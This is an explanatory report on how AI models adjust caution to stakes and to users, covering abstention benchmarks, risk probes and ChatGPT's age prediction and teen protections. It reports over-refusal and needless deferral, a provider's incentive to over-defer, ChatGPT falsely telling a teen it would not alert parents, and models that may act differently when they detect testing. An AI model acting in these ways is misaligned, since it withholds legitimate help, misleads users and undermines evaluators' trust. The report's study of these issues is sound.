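Their test probably overstates how well the probes work, because the researchers removed conversations with ambiguous stakes. The probes also made some odd mistakes on hand-written examples. One flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes could lower the score of a dangerous request, and so could hiding the request in a holiday plan. But as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting improved the probes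 considerably, so a provider could update one with little new data when its users change.

A system can also use information from past conversations. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes software that builds a profile of the user from them and gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, it allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or simply refuses.

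#### Sending the conversation to another model

OpenAI has built a form of adaptive caution into ChatGPT. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

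Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", that the system chose a model for each message, and that any switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder points out that users learn of a switch only if they ask. TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations* reports that OpenAI later sent sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant so that people would get help quickly.

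In terms of the rule, routing is a kind of deferral that inconveniences users little. They still get an answer, perhaps after a few seconds, so a provider can tolerate many false alarms. But someone who has chosen one model may resent getting another, and Turley was responding to strong reactions from users. The change to GPT-5 Instant also means that a safety test of the original reasoning model does not show how ChatGPT now handles the same messages.

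#### Written principles

Providers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave, including how to respond to context. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to be more cautious and more open about uncertainty when an overconfident mistake could cause serious harm. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic suggests that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. This resembles the third row of the table, where the assistant weighs a few high-stakes users against many low-stakes ones.

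Principles can cover situations that nobody listed in advance and that a classifier may not recognise. But "high stakes" has no numerical definition, so two testers could disagree about whether an answer complied with a principle. Publishing a principle also does not show how often the model follows it.

#### Asking the user

An assistant can ask about the stakes instead of guessing. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in which people seek help with sensitive matters such as health, money and relationships. Each scenario includes up to ten facts about the person, such as age, profession and emotional state. When six models received these facts along with the question, their average safety score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

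Few people would answer ten questions before getting any advice, so the researchers built RAISE, a system that picks the most useful questions and stops when it has enough information to answer. With an average of 2.7 questions, it improved safety scores by up to 31.6%, compared with 43.2% when the models had all the facts. Information about either mental health or emotional state alone improved the answers more than age, income or profession did.

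Some of these gains may not be gains in safety. The score averages sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user, so a warmer answer can score higher without preventing any harm. The answers to RAISE's questions also came from prepared profiles, whereas a real person may misunderstand a question about self-harm, lie or leave the conversation.

### Do models become more selective as the stakes rise?

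The simplest way to test whether a model can adjust its caution to the stakes is to tell it exactly how serious a mistake would be. This should be easier than real use, where the model has to infer the stakes, but the results are still mostly poor.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions with different scoring rules. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and a refusal scored 0, so a model should have answered only when it was at least 89% sure. On medical exam questions, the models averaged −0.62 per question when they did not know the scoring and −0.57 when they did, whereas refusing every question would have scored 0.

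In a more extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6–42% of difficult science questions. When the researchers replaced the question with a plain gamble with the same payoffs, they refused 93–99% of the time. The models could evidently do the arithmetic, but often failed to apply it when they also had a question to answer.

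The model did better when it answered, estimated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer in three separate requests. Its average score on the medical questions rose to −0.16. Putting all three steps into a single prompt did not help consistently. When the penalty for mistakes was small, using separate requests slightly reduced the scores.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with ten newer models. The researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained at any penalty. The researchers then discarded any answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold for that penalty. The table shows penalty-adjusted scores on Humanity's Last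 Exam, a very hard set of questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Its own decisions | Rule applied outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The outside rule improved all ten models' scores, but none scored above zero, which is what they would have scored by never answering. The rule relies on the model's stated confidence, which was far too high. Gemini-3-Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

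#### When the wording matters more than the stakes

An assistant can also defer often without responding to the stakes. Moon tested 12 versions of small open-weight models on factual questions, telling them how sure they had to be before answering. At a required certainty of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91%. But with that line, raising the required certainty from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points when it should have risen.

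A provider could therefore advertise a 91% abstention rate as evidence of caution when the real cause was one sentence in the instructions.

Training did not solve the problem either. Moon trained one model to answer only when it met a required certainty of 50% or 90%, then tested it at other thresholds. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%. But its caution almost disappeared when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", and it answered at least 93% of questions.

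Applying the rule outside the model worked better here too, at first. Moon used labelled examples to correct the model's confidence, then compared the corrected figure with the required certainty. As the requirement rose from 50% to 75% and 90%, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and 4%. But when Moon fitted the correction on one collection of trivia questions and used it with the same model on another, the system did worse at 75% than if it had abstained every time. Use drift could make an outside rule fail in the same way, so a provider would need to refit the correction for new uses.

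Other experiments found that models responded more to the stakes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when the instructions required more certainty. Without such instructions, it generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. By the rule, that threshold makes sense only if a wrong answer does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good, which may be true for trivia questions but not for questions about chest pain.

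Moon also cites an earlier case study in which four leading models abstained more as the required certainty rose. But when the required certainty was 75% or 90%, each model would have scored better by never answering. So larger models may respond more to stated stakes, but this does not show that they respond enough.

### Do models respond to the person's situation?

In real conversations, nobody states a penalty for mistakes, and the same request can be harmless from one person and risky from another.

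*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models adjust their caution to the user. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, pairs each of 157 short user profiles with requests that are risky only for that kind of user, such as a pregnant person asking to buy beer. The models received the profile, so they did not have to infer who the user was. On average, the 18 models tested refused 18.6% of the requests they should have refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, but it fulfilled only 69.5% of the same kinds of request when they were harmless for the user.

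The researchers then had each model write safety guidelines for the user before answering. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 83.5% without making it less helpful. But across the 15 models tested with this method, the average rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and some got worse. The models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current assistants, but the uneven gains suggest that a provider should test a written principle separately on each model.

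*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with everyday questions about health and money. A language model scored the safety of each answer twice, once for a general user and once for a specific person. When that person was highly vulnerable, such as someone with a chronic illness, heavy debts and no support, the score fell from 5 out of 7 to 3.

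The researchers then added up to five facts about the person to each question, which raised the score for vulnerable users to almost 4. For health questions, the five facts that people said they would mention included, on average, 4.5 of the five that professionals considered most relevant, so users' omissions don't explain most of the remaining gap. The models were given the most important facts but did not make full use of them. The size of the gap is less certain, because nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts, and the judge may give any answer a lower score after reading about someone's illness and debts.

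Some current models do much better in a business setting. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests AI agents on company tasks where the context determines what is safe. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 98.9% for safety at all three levels, while the lowest-scoring model fell from 85.9% at the first level to 52.2% at the third. Despite their high safety scores, Astra completed only 72% of tasks at the third level and Sol only 80%.

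That is strong evidence that the latest models can take context into account. But a company can write down who may approve a payment or read a file, whereas someone with a headache may not know that last week's fall is relevant, and so may not mention it unless the assistant asks.

### Objections to adaptive caution

#### False claims of expertise

If an assistant gives nurses more detailed advice about doses, anyone can get that advice by claiming to be a nurse. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested how current models handle this kind of claim in requests for help with hacking. It added a plausible background to 50 tasks, such as that the user worked on a security team or was testing a client's systems. This hardly changed the responses of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although the effect of context varied between models. Ignoring such claims protects a model from liars but also prevents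 it from giving honest professionals more help.

Stored memories can have the same effect even when the user doesn't lie. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) introduces a benchmark for assistants that remember earlier conversations, and argues that personal context can make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, a user who has often discussed hospital work might seem to have a professional reason for asking about a lethal dose.

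Under this rule, it seems sensible to let an unverified claim change the estimate only a little. If a user's claim to be a nurse lowers the estimated chance of high stakes from 10% to 5%, the bar falls from 0.92 to about 0.86. A verified account on a service for clinicians could justify a larger change. Even then, the assistant should consider whether the clinician is asking about a patient or about themselves.

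#### Answers that are too cautious

An assistant can avoid nearly all wrong answers by refusing to say anything useful. U-SafeBench partly rewards this, because it counts only a refusal as safe. An assistant that warned a depressed user about mixing alcohol with their medication, and then helped with the shopping, would fail.

Providers also have a reason to make their assistants defer too often. A provider may face a lawsuit and bad publicity if its assistant gives bad advice about chest pain, but the user bears most of the harm if the assistant sends them to a doctor they cannot afford. In the last row of the first table, a provider that ignored the harm from deferral would set the bar at 0.99 instead of 0.49.

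The best reply is to count unnecessary deferrals as failures, as the FDA's proposed tests would, and to choose the least disruptive deferral that works. Asking a short question or switching to a better model may remove much of the risk while still helping the user. An assistant can also answer the part of a question it is sure about. It might explain what a medicine is for while declining to say whether the user can safely double the dose.

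#### Unequal treatment

A model that adjusts its caution to the user treats people differently, and some of those differences are hard to defend. U-SafeBench includes profiles of people with criminal records. If a user with an arson conviction asks how to start a fire quickly, the benchmark counts only a refusal as correct, even though the person may be going camping. A model that refuses would score higher but could be treating that person less fairly.

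People who expect this treatment may hide a conviction or a history of depression, leaving the assistant with less information about the users it was supposed to protect. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that tools for detecting users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation and surveillance easier. A provider could reduce that risk by using only what the person says in the current conversation, but the assistant would miss other facts that might matter.

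An assistant sometimes needs to treat users differently. A pregnant user, for example, may need different advice about a medicine. Sensitive facts about a user should lead the assistant to add help before it withholds any. It could ask another question, add a warning or offer a crisis line while still answering. Testers can compare pairs of users who differ only in a trait that should not affect the risk, such as accent or nationality, and check whether the assistant defers more often for one than the other.

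Unequal accuracy is a less visible problem. A stakes classifier that works well in English but badly in Hausa gives Hausa speakers less protection, even if the rule is the same for everyone.

#### Missed cues

The system cannot infer the stakes if nothing in the conversation or the account indicates them. For example, a question about how long people can go without food may come from a student writing an essay or from someone with an eating disorder. The system may also miss hints spread over many messages, as assistants did in the tests in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers.

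Clarifying questions help, but an assistant that asked about eating disorders whenever someone mentioned food would soon become tiresome. The practical solution is to make the ordinary answer reasonably safe for people whose risk goes unnoticed. For a question about food, the assistant could give the facts without adding fasting tips, and briefly mention when going without food becomes dangerous. A message may also not reveal the user's age, which some providers try to predict.

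### Can one assessment cover every tier?

In principle, a provider could show that its assistant recognises each high-stakes use and meets the threshold for that use. The provider would then not have to guess beforehand which uses would become popular. But it could not show this with a single overall score, and the result would not stay valid indefinitely.

The test has to cover everything that affects the answer, including the account, the chat history and any router. A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, so *CyberDualEval* includes a background in which the user is benchmarking models.

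The opening example shows how much depends on recognising the stakes. The assistant there made serious errors in 0.4% of medical conversations, and the medical tier allowed 0.1%. Suppose the provider adds a careful mode that makes serious errors in 0.05% of medical conversations, but it switches on only when a classifier recognises the conversation as medical. The overall rate is then:

*share recognised × 0.05% + share missed × 0.4%*

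| Medical conversations recognised | Serious-error rate | Meets the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.25% | No |
| 55% | 0.21% | No |
| 86% | 0.10% | Just |
| 95% | 0.07% | Yes |

The first two rows use the detection rates McKenzie and colleagues measured when 1% of low-stakes conversations triggered false alarms. A more sensitive setting would catch more high-stakes conversations but also apply the careful mode to more people who do not need it. Even if the careful mode never made a serious error, the classifier would have to recognise at least 75% of medical conversations. The true requirement may be higher, because the conversations the classifier misses may also be harder for the model to interpret correctly.

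Use drift can cause an assistant that met the error limit to exceed it later. If the classifier recognises 90% of medical conversations, the error rate is 0.085%, and the assistant meets the limit. Suppose a new group of users then accounts for half of all medical conversations, and the classifier recognises only 60% of theirs. Overall recognition falls to 75% and the error rate rises to about 0.14%, although neither the model nor the classifier has changed.

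An assessment for several tiers would therefore need more than a list of difficult questions.

| What to test | A suitable test |
|---|---|
| Recognition of stakes | Real or realistic conversations from every tier and major language, including some with vague or scattered hints |
| Response to stakes | The same question several times, with only the consequences changed |
| Stability | Harmless rewording, false claims, jokes and misleading memories |
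| Fairness | Matched users who differ only in a trait that should not affect risk |
| Cost of deferral | What users do after a question, referral or refusal |

Some recent benchmarks cover parts of this. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) changes the context of 351 safety scenarios and also of ordinary commonsense questions. If a model fails only on the safety scenarios, testers can rule out a general difficulty with changes of context.

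*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tests separately whether models look for safety evidence and how they use it. A test that gave every model the evidence would not show which ones never look for it. In 900 scenarios from healthcare, fraud detection and three other fields, a model first decides whether to inspect the evidence before launching a system. If it does, it sees a finding and decides whether to stop, continue or reduce the risk. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150 and stopping scores 0, so launching makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60%.

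Each check of the 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 cases, so testing medical use separately in ten languages would take about 30,000. Testing use by children, legal questions or long conversations would require more. Automated judges could reduce the work, but doctors or lawyers would still have to check a sample of the results.

After launch, the provider should keep having people check a sample of unflagged conversations. If the classifier starts missing a larger share of high-stakes conversations, that should trigger a re-assessment, even if nobody has updated the model.

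## How do assistants infer that a user is a child, and what follows?

OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from their stated age and how they use their account, and applies stricter rules to users it classifies as minors. Its announcement and help page give no error rates, but according to a press report, the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The stricter rules have coincided with mixed changes in how ChatGPT answers teenagers in a crisis, and tests of those answers cannot show whether the rules prevent harm.

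### Why age is harder to infer than topic

An assistant can tell that a question about chest pain is about health, but it cannot tell from a question about losing five kilos in a month whether an adult or a 13-year-old typed it. An answer that suits the adult could be dangerous for the child. In a harder case, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), a policy statement by OpenAI's chief executive, says that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in creative writing.

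Users also have more reason to hide their age than their topic. Someone with symptoms usually wants the assistant to know about them, but a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has to hide their age.

A user's age applies to the whole account and changes slowly, so a provider can gather evidence over months instead of judging from a single message. But mistakes also last longer, because a child mistaken for an adult gets the adult rules in every conversation.

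### How ChatGPT's age prediction works

OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction in September 2025 and began using it on consumer accounts in January 2026. The process starts with the age a user gives at sign-up. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter rules and extra features that the company launched in August.

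A prediction model can treat people as minors even if they say they are adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists its signals as the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, adds the general topics a person discusses. Neither document explains how much weight each signal gets. Activity outside school hours might suggest a pupil, but it would also fit an adult with a daytime job.

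OpenAI says it applies the under-18 rules when a user's age is uncertain. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) set out this default from the start and promised that adults could prove their age. The prediction can change later, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the teen version.

An account in the teen version stays active, but ChatGPT shows it no adverts and reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations.

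An adult mistakenly placed under ChatGPT's teen protections gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and tells OpenAI the person's date of birth or an estimate of their age. After a successful check, ChatGPT removes the protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

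### How often does it get age wrong?

The 12% figure, the share of minors the system took for adults, comes from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Engadget estimates that about 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would put 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The 12% figure describes an earlier stage of the system. The report gives no figure for adults taken for minors.

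The 12% figure may also make the prediction model look more accurate than it is. Ofcom found in 2024 that 22% of children aged 8 to 17 with social media accounts had given an age of 18 or over. If ChatGPT's young users claim to be adults equally often, and the 12% is a share of all young users, the system would be missing more than half of those who lied (12 ÷ 22), because those who told the truth needed no prediction. Providers should therefore report the error rate separately for minors who claim to be adults.

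An independent test suggests that ChatGPT can fail to move children who are registered as adults to its teen version. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, describes several accounts that testers registered as belonging to 19-year-olds. The testers then posed as young teenagers and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but did not move any of the accounts to the teen version.

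Seven days and a handful of accounts are too few to establish an error rate, and the system may need a longer history. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated default, since a user's age is clearly in doubt when they register as 19 and then claim to be 13. Either the registered age outweighs almost everything else, or OpenAI applies its default more narrowly than the wording suggests.

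#### The alternatives

| Method | Evidence on accuracy | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds with social media accounts gave an adult age (Ofcom, 2024) | The child lies |
| Prediction from use | 12% of minors passed as adults at one stage (ChatGPT) | An adult has a teenager's habits, or the reverse |
| Face estimation | Average error of 3.1 years for the best program on visa photos (NIST, 2024) | A 16-year-old looks 19 |
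| Identity document | No rate from OpenAI | The child borrows a document, or an adult has none |
| App-store or device signal | No rate from Anthropic, which uses one | A parent's account is on the child's phone |

The rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. An average error of 3.1 years is small for a 40-year-old but large for someone close to 18. A provider can allow for this by accepting only faces that look at least 25, but then many people in their early twenties need another check. NIST found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

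Services often combine these methods. An adult who appeals ChatGPT's age prediction with a selfie may be using one estimate to overrule another. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* notes that the appeal still relies on conventional biometric checks. A document is stronger evidence of a date of birth but intrudes more on privacy.

### How many adults end up in the teen version?

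If most users are adults, even a small error rate can put many of them in the teen version. Suppose an assistant has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and the provider can choose among three settings for its age predictor. All the figures are invented.

| Setting | Minors recognised | Adults taken for minors | Minors in teen version | Adults in teen version | Adults as a share of the teen version |
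|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 75% | 1% | 75,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 88% | 5% | 88,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| Cautious | 97% | 20% | 97,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

Moving from the middle setting to the cautious one puts 9,000 more minors and 135,000 more adults in the teen version, or 15 adults for each extra minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the teen version protects a child and how easily an adult can leave it. Restricting 15 adults for each extra minor may be reasonable if most adults can appeal in two minutes and the restriction prevents serious harm, but not if the teen version protects hardly anyone.

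The mix of users matters as much as the setting. If only 2% of users were minors and the predictor's error rates stayed the same, the middle setting would put 17,600 minors and 49,000 adults in the teen version, so about 74% of the people there would be adults. A provider therefore cannot assume that a setting it chose for a homework app will suit an office assistant.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in the teen version of ChatGPT and worried about what they would have to reveal to get out. These complaints show that the system sometimes mistakes adults for teenagers, but not how often.

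### Do the stricter rules work?

OpenAI trains its models to follow separate principles for users under 18. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* asks for extra care with self-harm, romantic role play, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The August 2026 version adds that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

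The Youth AI Safety Institute compared ChatGPT before and after the August launch. Its clinical advisers had picked out 201 mental health prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds in both periods.

| Response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
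| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |

The change from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance, but the fall in questions is too large for that. Before the launch, ChatGPT often asked whether the user felt faint or had taken anything, and the answers could have shown how urgent the situation was. An assistant that asks fewer questions has less chance to infer the stakes, so the teen version seems to have lost one of the more useful forms of caution.

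The overall figures also leave out large differences between conditions. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 responses about ADHD, but the clinicians judged that none of them needed one.

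Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, especially on eating disorders. ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories and identified fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as signs of danger. It also refused all the romantic and sexual role play in the main set of prompts, but it had done so before the new version launched, so this was not an improvement.

Other protections were easy to avoid. During the study hours a parent had set, a teenager could get a finished assignment by deleting the prefix "@study". When study mode was off, ChatGPT completed the homework in all 80 tests, usually after showing a reminder about study mode. Before the launch, it had done so in about 80% of tests. The rules also made no detectable distinction between a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, although their needs can differ more than those of a 17-year-old and an adult.

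The two rounds of testing took place weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences. The testers sent scripted messages and did not measure whether real teenagers sought help or came to less harm. On its web page, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute discloses funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and says it keeps editorial control.

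OpenAI has begun publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from under-18s, and its launch announcement mentions promising early results for learning. Neither is evidence that injuries or suicides have fallen. OpenAI introduced the teen version gradually, so it could have compared teenagers who received it early with similar teenagers who did not have it yet. Even counting how many teenagers opened a crisis link would come closer to measuring outcomes than scoring the wording of replies again.

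### Other providers

Anthropic bars anyone under 18 from using Claude. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in March that this age limit relied on what users said about themselves. Anthropic has since added other checks. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the mobile app uses age information from app stores, which some US states now require the stores to share. Minors may be able to avoid this check by using the website.

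Anthropic also changed its privacy policy in July 2026 so that it can ask some users for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said this applied to a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Crónica Viva's *Claude exigirá identificación a usuarios con cuentas sospechosas* (2026), a Peruvian news report, says people Anthropic suspects are minors must show a document to regain access.

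The table adds policies that Google, Character.AI and Meta announced between 2025 and January 2026, some of which may have changed since.

| Provider | How it identifies minors | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stated age and prediction | A teen version from age 13 |
| Anthropic | Stated age, app-store signals, documents in some cases | No access to Claude |
| Google | Age on the account, with prediction on trial in the US from 2025 | Stricter rules in Gemini, and parental supervision for under-13s |
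| Character.AI | Stated age, prediction and outside checks | No open-ended chat with characters from November 2025 |
| Meta | Stated age and prediction | A pause in teenagers' access to AI characters, though not to its general assistant |

Excluding children is simpler to explain than offering a teen version, and the provider does not have to decide how to answer a child. But an adult mistaken for a child loses the whole service instead of a few subjects, and a 16-year-old whom one company turns away may choose an assistant with weaker protections. Excluding children from Claude also does not keep them away from Anthropic's models, because other companies build products on those models. Anthropic tells organisations that serve minors to add their own safeguards, which may include age verification.

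### What does a provider have to know?

Several laws impose duties only when a provider knows that a user is a child. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to general services that have "actual knowledge" of a particular child's age. A general service does not have to investigate users' ages, but it has actual knowledge if it asks for a date of birth and the answer shows that the user is 12.

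A 12-year-old may tell an assistant their age while asking about homework, and the software may use that fact in its reply without any employee seeing it. Whether the company then has actual knowledge of the child's age is an open legal question. The test with the 19-year-old accounts shows that this situation is realistic, although COPPA would not have applied to those testers, who said they were 13.

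A rule based on actual knowledge gives companies a reason not to find out whether a user is a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its regulations in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. The amendments extended the rules to biometric data and tightened the limits on keeping children's data. The FTC could not remove the actual-knowledge test because Congress wrote it into COPPA.

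California has passed two laws that take different approaches. SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. It defines them partly by whether they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general assistant might qualify even if its provider never advertised companionship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users of any age. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit content.

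As enacted in 2025, California's AB 1043 requires operating systems, from 1 January 2027, to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device. They must send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law treats an app's developer as knowing the bracket it receives, although the bracket can be wrong because no proof of age is required. If the developer has clear and convincing evidence of a different age, it must rely on that instead. A child's repeated statements to an assistant might meet that standard.

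| Measure | Does it depend on knowing a user's age? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Yes, for general services | Parental consent for data on under-13s |
| California SB 243 | Partly | Suicide procedure for everyone, extra duties for known minors |
| California AB 1043 | It supplies the knowledge | Age brackets for apps from 2027 |
| New York's companion law | No | Suicide procedure and regular reminders that the chatbot is AI, from November 2025 |
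| UK Online Safety Act | It requires providers to assess whether children use a service | Strong age checks for pornography and some other content, from July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | Ban on exploiting age-related vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm, from February 2025 |

Other US states have put the duty on app stores. Utah passed the first such law in 2025 and Texas followed, but a federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in Congress in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* describes the existing rules as a patchwork and argues that verification should be only a starting point. It also points to the FTC's inquiry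 into companion chatbots, which began in September 2025.

The UK's Online Safety Act does not accept a user's stated age as a strong check, and it requires some services to repeat their assessment when more children start using them. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The UK's data protection code for children lets providers either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risk or give everyone the protections meant for children.

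The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors who can use them, but does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to find out which users are minors. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* reports that European regulators have opened inquiries under that Act into whether AI systems protect children adequately. Article 5 of the AI Act also applies to assistants outside the high-risk tier, but it is narrow, and a merely careless answer to a child would probably not count as exploitation.

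### Privacy, access and confidential help

To find the minority of users who are children, a provider has to analyse the behaviour of adults as well. OpenAI lets people avoid this by verifying their age, if verification is available for their account, but that also intrudes on their privacy. Altman concedes that asking adults for identity documents compromises their privacy but considers it worthwhile. Persona's seven-day deletion rule for ChatGPT reduces the risk, though users have to trust the company to follow it, and SC Media reports criticism of its data retention policies.

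The case for an age check is strongest where adults and children need different answers, as with sexual content. It is much weaker for protections that barely inconvenience adults, such as offering a crisis line or not pretending to have feelings. A provider can give those to everyone, as New York's law partly requires, without asking anyone to prove their age. This would also protect children whom the age predictor misses, as well as vulnerable adults.

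Teenagers also have an interest in privacy, especially from their parents. In his 2025 statement, Altman said that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. For many families, an early warning could save a life. But one of the institute's fictional teenagers, a 14-year-old, wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him, so alerting him could be more dangerous than staying silent.

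Missing alerts were the more common problem in the institute's tests. Testers created more than a dozen linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI said accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts could work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer. Accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts in total, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

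ChatGPT also told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, although parental alerts were switched on. That is worse than either a clear promise of confidentiality that is kept or a clear warning, because a teenager may disclose something after trusting a promise that OpenAI does not intend to keep. Doctors and counsellors who work with teenagers commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at the start. An assistant could do the same, and could let a teenager choose another trusted adult to receive alerts when a parent is the danger.
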